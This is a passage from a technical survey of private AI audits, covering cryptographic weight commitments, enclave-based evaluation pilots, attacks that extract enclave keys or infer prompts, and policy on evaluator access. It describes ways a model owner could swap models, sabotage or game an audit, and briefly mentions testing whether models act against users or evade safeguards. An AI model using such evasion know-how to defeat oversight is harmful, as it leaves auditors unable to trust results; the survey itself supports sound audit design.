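The usual remedy for substitution is for the owner to publish a commitment to its weights before the audit. The fingerprint in *Blind Justice* served this purpose for models with at most a few dozen weights. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, which does the same for much larger models.

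Arc covers training, everyday use and later audits. After training, the model owner holds a receipt with commitments to the training data and the model. When a customer gets a prediction, the receipt grows to include commitments to the customer's input and the answer, along with the parties' signatures. If the customer later asks for an audit of that prediction, everyone has to enter the same data and model again, and the protocol checks them against the receipt.

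The difficult part is checking a secret model against a commitment without revealing the model. Suppose the weights are (2, 1) and the parties compute modulo the prime 101. The owner uses the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial,

g(z) = 2z + z²,

and publishes a commitment to it. In the audit, it enters its weights as secret shares. The parties then draw a random number, say 10, and evaluate the polynomial at that point using the shares. The right weights give 120, which is 19 modulo 101, and the owner has to prove that the committed polynomial also gives 19 there. If the owner had entered (2, 2), the shares would give 220, which is 18, and it could not produce a valid proof.

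A cheating owner could pass the check by luck, because two different polynomials can agree at some points. With two weights, they agree at no more than 2 of the 101 possible points. Arc uses a prime of about 250 bits, so the chance is negligible even for a model with millions of weights. The auditor could also learn something about the weights from the result, 19, so the owner first commits to a random mask. With a mask of 50, the parties see only the sum, 69.

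This check is fast because the powers of 10 are public, so each party can evaluate the polynomial on its own shares without exchanging messages. The parties only have to open one number at the end. Checking a fingerprint made with an ordinary hash function takes far more work, because the parties have to recompute the hash on hidden weights and hashes consist largely of nonlinear operations.

### What Arc's checks cost

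Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with a version that uses the hash function SHA-3 and with one that commits to every number separately. The table shows how much time each adds to secure training with three semi-honest parties on a local network. They extrapolated some of the longest times.

| Model | Training | Arc adds | Hash adds | Separate commitments add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 weights | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
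| LeNet, 431,000 weights | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet variant, 3.9 million weights | 15 hours | 4.1 min | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, 85 million weights | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

An audit runs predictions, which take much less computation than training, so the same checks add proportionally more time. Lycklama and colleagues report that the checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, adding a few seconds for the small models and a few minutes for BERT. With the hash function, checking one prediction by the AlexNet variant took over 30 hours on a slow connection.

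Converting the shares from numbers modulo 2⁶⁴ to numbers modulo the large prime takes between 35 and 66 per cent of the time Arc adds. The computing parties can keep the converted and checked model for later predictions, so an audit needs this work done only once. If the check takes five minutes and the audit has 385 items, it adds less than a second per item. For a model with 8 billion weights, the five minutes would become about eight hours if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights.

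A customer's receipt takes up only 720 bytes whatever the size of the model, while separate commitments for BERT would need 11 GB.

All these figures are for three computing parties. Lycklama and colleagues chose that setting because it allows the fastest protocols, and they expect two parties to need more time. For an audit run by only the auditor and the owner, the figures are therefore best treated as a lower limit.

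Arc also deals with an owner who breaks off an audit that is going badly. Its audit phase must identify any party who causes a failure, so the owner can't pass off sabotage as a technical fault. Protocols that do this are slow, so the parties first use a faster one that stops if somebody cheats. They repeat the audit with the slower protocol only if that happens, and the commitments guarantee that everyone enters the same inputs the second time.

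### Fusion: hidden copies and known answers

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) catches false computations without new cryptography. The client makes several copies of each private item, adds public items whose answers it knows, and shuffles everything. It then runs the batch through an ordinary semi-honest protocol. It accepts the results if the model does well enough on the public items and gives the same answer to every copy of each private one.

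To falsify an answer, the owner has to change all the copies of one item in the same way and leave everything else alone. Suppose the client has two items, makes two copies of each, and adds two public items. The owner sees six hidden items, which form 15 possible pairs, and only two of those pairs are copies of the same item. Its chance of success is 2/15. With R items, B copies of each and T public items, where T is at least B, the chance is at most

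R / C(RB + T, B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 512 items with five copies each and 100 public items, this is about 1 in 2 trillion.

This requires (RB + T)/R runs per item. Larger batches need fewer copies for the same security, and they divide the runs on public items among more items. The table gives results for ResNet50 over a long-distance connection, with 100 public items and Cheetah as the underlying protocol.

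| Items | Copies of each | Runs per item | Time per item | Traffic per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 34.2 min | 42.9 GB |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 16.9 min | 21.2 GB |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 11.3 min | 14.2 GB |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 8.7 min | 10.9 GB |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that Fusion's largest batch ran 1.18 times faster per item than semi-honest CrypTFlow2, but that speed comes from Cheetah. Fusion is 5.2 times slower than Cheetah alone, so an audit of 512 images would take about three days instead of 14 hours. It is still much faster than general-purpose protocols with malicious security. On a small speech-recognition network, it ran 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier protocol of that kind.

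Dong and colleagues worry about a provider who saves money by using a poor model, so their accuracy check rejects models that score too low. In an audit, an owner can easily pass this check by entering a better model than the one it sells. The copies are more useful, because they expose an owner who causes random errors or changes models during the run. But the auditor has to compare the answers, so it must either see all of them or use extra equality tests inside the protocol.

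Fusion doesn't protect the test items from an owner who deviates from its semi-honest protocol, because it relies on that protocol for privacy and checks only the answers. Chen and colleagues rightly object that such an owner can bypass checks of this kind by returning correct results while stealing the inputs.

### Conan and SHARK: checking every step

To protect the items as well, the parties have to check the messages. In Conan, the auditor checks them with the kind of tag that Muse uses against a dishonest auditor. The auditor now keeps the secret number α, and the owner holds tags on its weights and shares. If the owner changes one of these values, its tag no longer matches.

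The owner first uses the tags to commit to its model. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model reaches a certain accuracy on a dataset the client chose. The proof reveals nothing beyond that fact. The owner needs the dataset to produce the proof, so an auditor should use public questions at this stage. The parties then run the secret items through the protocol, and the tags ensure that the owner uses the weights it committed to.

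Conan took 11.4 seconds for an MNIST image and 75.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image over a long-distance connection. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take nearly nine days. On a local network, the layers took about 44 seconds per image, compared with 12.9 seconds for Gazelle, a semi-honest protocol, on the same neural network design. The hardware differed, so the factor of 3.4 is only a rough guide to how much the extra security slows inference.

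Chen and colleagues tested only these two small image networks. They argue that the method also works for transformers, but functions such as exponentials and division need thousands of gates each. Conan also assumes that the auditor is semi-honest. Only the auditor who holds α can check a tag, so customers and a second auditor cannot use the commitment.

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) builds on function secret sharing and protects both parties. In the semi-honest version, an owner can reverse the result of a comparison by flipping the bit it looks up in its key, and the auditor can't tell. SHARK authenticates the keys so that the parties can detect such changes.

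Someone still has to generate the keys honestly. *Shark*'s code, published by kanav99, generates them in a separate step on both machines, which is convenient for measuring speed. In an audit, a dealer would have to generate them elsewhere and give each party only its own keys.

*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a faster successor to SHARK, introduces a way to authenticate a newer type of comparison key that is half the size. It performs 1.49 to 2.69 times better than SHARK and needs 66.7 per cent less communication for BERT-base. It also supports GPT models.

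Without a dealer, two parties have fewer options. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues still called malicious security for two-party transformer inference an open challenge.

### From committed weights to the service on sale

Even with a perfect protocol, a commitment to the weights doesn't cover everything a customer uses. Companies usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's question. Filters may block some questions or answers, and a router may send easy questions to a smaller model. An owner can therefore commit to the weights it deploys and still get a score that doesn't reflect how the service behaves. For example, a model may answer dangerous questions in the audit that a filter would have blocked, or the company may switch off that filter for certain customers.

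The owner could also commit to these parts, and the parties could include them in the run. A long system prompt would slow down every question, as worked examples do. Based on the figures in *FuseFSS*, a filter the size of BERT-base would add only about a second and 14 GB of keys for a short text. Routing is harder because the parties may have to run every model the router could pick to hide its choice, as with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

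The audit's fixed-point weights may also differ slightly from the ones customers use. The parties therefore have to agree on a conversion rule before the owner commits, or the commitment will be to a different model from the one the owner sells.

Then somebody has to link the commitment to the live service. A regulator could sign it after the audit, as in some earlier systems for certifying fairness that Lycklama and colleagues describe, but a signature helps customers only if they can check that their own answers come from the certified model. Arc's receipts let them do so. When the company runs the model on its own servers without encryption, its signature alone isn't enough, so Arc also requires a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the answer. Producing such a proof takes much longer than producing the answer. To save time, the company could sign a receipt for every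 answer and later prove only the ones an auditor selects at random. If 5 per cent of the answers came from another model, checking 100 answers would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of them.

A simpler test uses Fusion's idea of known answers. The auditor buys the public service's answers to questions it doesn't need to keep secret, then mixes those questions into the hidden run, where the owner can't tell them from the secret items. If the audited model answers them differently from the service, something has changed. If the two models disagree on 5 per cent of such questions, asking 100 would again expose the swap 99.4 per cent of the time, but if they disagree on only 1 per cent, that falls to 63 per cent.

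This test works only if the service chooses its answers without randomness or the auditor compares many answers to each question. The auditor must also allow for a few mismatches caused by approximations in the protocol. The owner must commit to the audited model before the auditor buys any answers, since the owner could otherwise train the model to reproduce them.

The test doesn't stop the company from changing the service later, so the auditor would have to keep buying answers through accounts the company can't recognise, and the company would have to publish a new commitment with every update. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of the software it is running, is another way to check that the service still matches what the auditor tested. It can cover the filters and the system prompt as well as the weights.

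## Audits run in secure enclaves: the 2024 and 2026 pilots

Attestation is also used in a different approach, which runs the whole audit in a secure enclave. The auditor and the owner both send their secrets to the enclave, which runs the model on the test items at almost full speed and releases only the agreed output. The enclave takes the place of the trusted referee in the definition of security, so both sides have to trust its hardware and software. Anthropic and Google chose enclaves over cryptographic protocols when they piloted secret audits with outside organisations.

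### How an enclave keeps two secrets

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so the company that runs the machine sees only ciphertext there. The key disappears when the enclave stops.

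Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the test items to the model owner, so Trask and colleagues describe how the auditor can check which program is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs a report listing these fingerprints. The report must include a random number supplied by the auditor, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The auditor uses this key to set up the connection for its test items, so they can't end up on a different machine.

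A fingerprint is only useful if the auditor knows which software it belongs to. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program, and therefore the same fingerprint. A single outsider who gets a different fingerprint can expose substituted software. The chip's firmware is closed source, so the auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for that layer, but the auditor can set a minimum version and refuse anything older.

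The owner then uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor uploads its test items and scoring code. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved the code. If the owner's code would reveal trade secrets, the owner can black out parts of it. The enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as matrix addition, none of which can send data out. An owner could therefore keep part of its architecture secret, which the two-party protocols don't allow.

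### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this procedure with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial run with public material. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret tests. The enclave was an AMD processor with an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

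Each organisation put its real material on its own server, along with a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using only the mock versions. Both organisations read the code, checked the attestation and approved the run. The enclave then sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which would probably take much longer if real secrets and lawyers were involved.

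The trial didn't show that either organisation would trust an enclave with anything valuable. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company might not accept for an unreleased model.

### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The 2026 pilot used real confidential material. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, without showing Google their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names them as AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. PySyft is OpenMined's software for submitting and approving code.

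AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The unseen reserve prompts covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

The model ran in Google's cloud on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The GPU was attached to an Intel processor with TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them, and decrypted and graded the outputs itself.

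Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. The technical paper supports a weaker claim, because Trask and colleagues list several points at which AVERI had to rely on Google:

- Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary parts, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the enclave couldn't check all of it against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
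- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because they require Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own service verified and signed the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud company has no interest in the result, but in this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, supplied the uninspected code and vouched for the attestation. The pilot protected Google's weights from AVERI much better than it protected AVERI's prompts from Google. It still protected the prompts against accidental contamination, since they never entered Google's ordinary logs.

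The paper reports no scores, so readers can't tell how safe the model was or whether unseen prompts produced a different score from familiar ones. It also doesn't give the number of prompts or the running time, and its figure for the slowdown, under 5 per cent, comes from NVIDIA, the maker of the GPU. Readers have to trust AVERI's grading, because it took place outside the enclave. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

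### Attestable Audits: a score that customers can check

In both pilots, the result went to the tester. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) also wanted customers to be able to check that they are using the model that earned the score. Their enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test items, runs the test, and signs a statement that links these hashes to a single total. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log. The company later serves the model from another enclave, which won't start if the weights don't match the log. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer and the model to the score.

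This closes most of the gap between the audited model and the service the company sells, but the company must also run that whole service in enclaves, including the filters and system prompt.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. To fit the model into memory, the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU.

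| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the expense came from working without a GPU. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the total overhead over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor rather than the enclave.

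The three runs with 4-bit weights differed in accuracy only by chance, but all of them scored well below the 16-bit model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this gap to the lower precision and a shorter context. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

Even this slow prototype compares well with full encryption. At 1.84 tokens per second, it would generate 385 answers of 300 tokens each in about 17 hours, at a cost of under $7. The earlier estimate for the same answers under full encryption was 3,100 GPU-hours.

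### Speed on current GPUs

GPUs that support enclaves remove most of the remaining overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on an H100 and found that the enclave reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent. The loss shrank with larger batches or longer prompts. Enclaves on an Intel processor reduced throughput by under 10 per cent, but by 12 to 24 per cent when the model was spread over two processors. Such processors are still much slower than GPUs. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model took 11.1 seconds per request in an Intel enclave without a GPU, compared with 0.41 seconds on an H20 GPU in confidential mode.

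Larger models need several GPUs, but Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5 per cent on four of these newer GPUs and 3 per cent on eight.

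Standard software can lose 30 to 40 per cent of its performance, because the processor sends the GPU many small commands and each encrypted command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long in the enclave. When the researchers recorded all the commands once and sent them as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

The largest current models need many machines, and Asad and Grunseid measured only one. Trask and colleagues leave such clusters to future work.

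### Attacks on enclaves and the vendors' replies

An enclave has to resist attacks by the company that runs the machine, and recent work shows that it sometimes can't. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist, and an auditor who checks the report will find nothing wrong. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs with no protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the equipment costs under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in an earlier estimate for such a set-up.

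Intel and AMD both replied in October 2025 that their enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that it plans no mitigations. In December 2025, however, AMD released firmware against a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope too.

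Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the cloud company usually houses the machine and runs the software that manages it. Under the vendors' position, the customer must trust the company to house the machine but need not trust it to run that software, which is an odd distinction.

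Whether this is acceptable in an audit depends on who owns the data centre. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that attestation shows what software is running but not where. They add a second signature, from the cloud company, to prove that the machine is in its data centre. They assume that the company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from tampering. This would help an auditor if a neutral company hosted the enclave, but not if the model owner did. A neutral host may be hard to find for Google's models, because the other large cloud companies compete with Google.

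Some attacks need no physical access. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at Google, showed that the operator of a machine with Intel TDX can infer the prompts sent to a Llama model inside the enclave. The memory stays encrypted, but the operator can observe which parts of it the program uses when it looks up the tokens. According to *OTRO* (2026), the reconstructed prompts were over 90 per cent similar to the originals. Google operated the same type of enclave in its pilot. Nothing suggests that it tried this attack, but the attack would target what AVERI wanted to hide.

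According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if programmers follow its guidelines. An auditor should therefore ask for a token lookup whose memory use doesn't depend on the prompt. BumbleBee's hidden token lookup already has this property.

AMD's enclaves have had a more serious failure. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious operator read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack used only software and succeeded every time.

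### Enclaves and two-party protocols compared

The table compares a GPU enclave with the two fastest cryptographic approaches. The times are for a model with about 8 billion parameters. The enclave times are estimates, equal to the time of an ordinary run plus 8 per cent.

| | Enclave | Two parties and a dealer | Fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the auditor trusts with its items | The chip maker, the host and the authors of the software | The dealer, and the owner to follow the protocol | Nobody, if the encryption is sound |
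| Whom the owner trusts with its weights | The same three | The dealer, and the auditor to follow the protocol | Nobody, if it masks the noise properly |
| 385 one-letter answers | About 13 seconds | 1.1 hours | 10 GPU-hours |
| One answer of 300 tokens | Seconds | 24 minutes | 8 hours |
| Largest language model run | At least 229 billion parameters | 13 billion | 8 billion |

An enclave also runs the owner's actual model, without fixed-point numbers or polynomial approximations. It can run filters, a grader or an agent's tools as ordinary programs. An enclave is currently the only practical choice for a large model or long answers.

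An enclave holds the owner's weights and the auditor's test items in readable form inside the processor, so an attacker who breaks it can take them all at once, and neither party may notice. In a two-party protocol, the owner never hands over its weights. An auditor who cheats has to extract them a little at a time, so one audit would expose only a small part of a large model. The test items are less safe, since an owner who breaks the rules of a semi-honest protocol may be able to learn them all. Full encryption protects the test items best, because the owner handles only ciphertexts.

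The enclave's memory key disappears after the run, so an attacker generally has to have an attack ready during the audit. With full encryption, the owner could keep the ciphertexts and read the test items years later if somebody broke the scheme. This risk matters little for questions the auditor will soon retire, but more for medical records.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and an auditor can then refuse older versions. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so the physical attack will keep working on them.

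The parties could also combine the two methods by letting an enclave act as the dealer. Since a dealer never receives the weights or the test items, an attacker who broke into the enclave would still need one party's record of the messages to learn either. The audit would be as slow as any other with a dealer, but the parties would no longer have to find an organisation they both trust.

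## Proposals and agreements for private third-party audits

The enclave pilots went ahead because Anthropic and Google volunteered. Since 2025, several policy papers and a US government research agreement have explored ways to make such audits routine. Most do more to protect the company's model than to protect the auditor's questions.

### Why auditors' secrets get the least protection

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem formally. Each party has a set of information it wants to keep private, P, and a set it requires from the other party, R. With m for the model owner and e for the evaluator, they have a mutual privacy problem when

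Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. Evaluators want information that owners guard, such as token scores, internal values and training details. Owners want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed limits and handle secrets safely. The easiest way to check this is to watch the evaluators at work, which exposes the test questions even though the owners have no use for them.

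Bucknall and colleagues find that current practice protects evaluators' confidential information less well than model owners'. Most tests run through the owner's API. Some companies offer certain customers "zero data retention", but it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify it. The organisers of ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one. Several technical proposals also fail to keep the evaluator's tests private, because they require the owner to approve the audit code or assume that the owner can see the whole audit.

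The paper attributes this partly to bargaining power. Evaluations are voluntary, so an owner that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline the evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal requirement could shift that power to evaluators and put the model's security at risk.

They also argue that evaluators may need to hide their methods and metrics. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test. Similarly, an owner who knows an evaluator will report only the true positive rate can raise it by making the model say "yes" more often. Hidden marking doesn't solve this, because both parties normally have to know the scoring rule to compute the score together. An auditor with a secret metric would have to receive the individual answers and score them alone,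 which reveals more about the model.

The paper suggests a neutral intermediary, cryptography or secure hardware as remedies. It states that cryptographic work on private audits had so far protected only the model. This overlooks PrivFair (2022) and TRUCE (2024), which also protect the test data.

### Three proposals and whose secrets they cover

In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are more optimistic about existing tools. They describe two projects that used OpenMined's software. In 2023, the video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server. Outside researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data, and Dailymotion approved the code before it ran on the real data. The researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately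 promote highly suggestive videos. This arrangement protected only Dailymotion's secrets, since the company read both the research question and the code. The other project, the 2024 enclave trial, was designed to hide the test items too, although Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Two projects are weak evidence for this, especially since the enclave trial used only public material. Beers and Toner's assessment is also not fully independent, because OpenMined thanks their research centre for early funding and support.

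Their legal argument is stronger, because in both projects the company could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want the law to protect auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals, and to require companies to accept some research they would rather decline. They base this on a proposed US law that would make social media companies give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

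NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the US standards agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreement covers evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, so it includes audits with secret test data. The partners will use the same software, PySyft, and its successors, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't require any company to take part.

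*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) starts from the developer's security concerns. It was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. The report draws on the views of 39 experts and rates the risks of each type of access, from sending queries to changing the weights. These risks include model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Nearly all of them concern the developer's assets or the misuse of its model.

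The recommended safeguards include enclaves for access to weights, contracts that protect intellectual property, and login details that expire automatically. Two others, logging and reviewing the evaluator's sessions and checking the queries for suspicious patterns, would conflict with a secret test because the developer can't do them in the usual way without reading the queries. The developer has reason to want these checks, since a few thousand full lists of token scores can be enough to extract a model's last layer. In a secret audit, the parties would have to replace the checks with limits on the number of runs and on what the auditor receives.

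Hurel and colleagues present their framework as a starting point. They note that no shared international standard for evaluators' access existed when they wrote it.

### The access companies grant in late 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations. Evaluators with this access send questions and see only the outputs. Since January, the leading companies have begun to bring evaluators into their offices.

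In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026) sets out the terms in a Ukrainian news report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives the terms of its six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

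| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models with their raw reasoning, plus selected internal evaluations and transcripts |
| Equipment | Anthropic's laptops and offices | OpenAI's devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
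| Possible redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The OpenAI arrangement is more restrictive. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the project (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

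These arrangements let evaluators see far more than a score, but they are poorly suited to keeping a test secret. For example, Transluce may run some of its own evaluations, but only in OpenAI's environment. An evaluator using a company's equipment can't be sure that the company isn't reading the test questions.

Anthropic can require METR to remove details of its model architecture from published reports. An auditor who learned the architecture through a two-party protocol would probably face a similar restriction.

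### What the rules require

Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord. But working with an outside auditor doesn't guarantee that the auditor's questions will stay secret.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about access. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to internal parts of the model and versions without safeguards. They add that the code doesn't define appropriate access. The commitment covers what the evaluator can see but doesn't stop the company from seeing the evaluator's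 questions.

Under Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Bucknall and colleagues see this as an early form of accreditation, which could assure the public that an evaluator is competent without revealing the evaluator's tests. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need.

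News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so more binding rules may follow. For now, a company could meet the commitments described above with a system that receives every test question in plain text.

Evaluators have focused on independence. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to be open about their methods, which an evaluator would have to reconcile with any need to keep its test secret.

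### Cryptographic secrecy or a contract

The main argument for technical secrecy is that a contract can't stop test questions from getting into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues support this by citing *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (R. Xu and colleagues, 2024), which found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. However, that study used well-known public math problem sets, which no contract protected. Neither Trask and colleagues nor Bucknall and colleagues give an example of a private test that leaked despite a contract, although such a leak would be hard to detect.

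If the questions stay secret, an auditor can use them for longer, which matters when experts have spent months writing them. Beers and Toner add that private companies could then treat their test questions as intellectual property and build an auditing business on them. Secrecy is also valuable when the questions contain dangerous information, for example about biological weapons.

But hiding the test data doesn't make an auditor independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard because it can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report for fear of not being invited back. Hidden test data wouldn't remove this pressure, since the company would still choose its next auditor.

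Others object that a secret test of a finished model misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warning signs. To study these risks, auditors have to read internal documents and talk to employees, and a benchmark score can't replace that work, however well the protocol protects the benchmark.

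Secrecy can also make the test itself worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic, which said after an early audit by METR (then called ARC) that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can share more information about its model without seeing the test. They accept that the auditors might then spend time rediscovering things the company already knew, but consider independence worth the lost time.

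Under a contract, the company runs its ordinary model and promises to delete the questions and never train on them. This needs no special computation, whereas even a few hundred written answers would take thousands of GPU-hours under full encryption or petabytes of keys from a dealer. The company could also restrict the questions to a "clean team", which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as staff who may see confidential information but are kept apart from competitive decisions. For an audit, the team would also have to be separate from the people who prepare training data.

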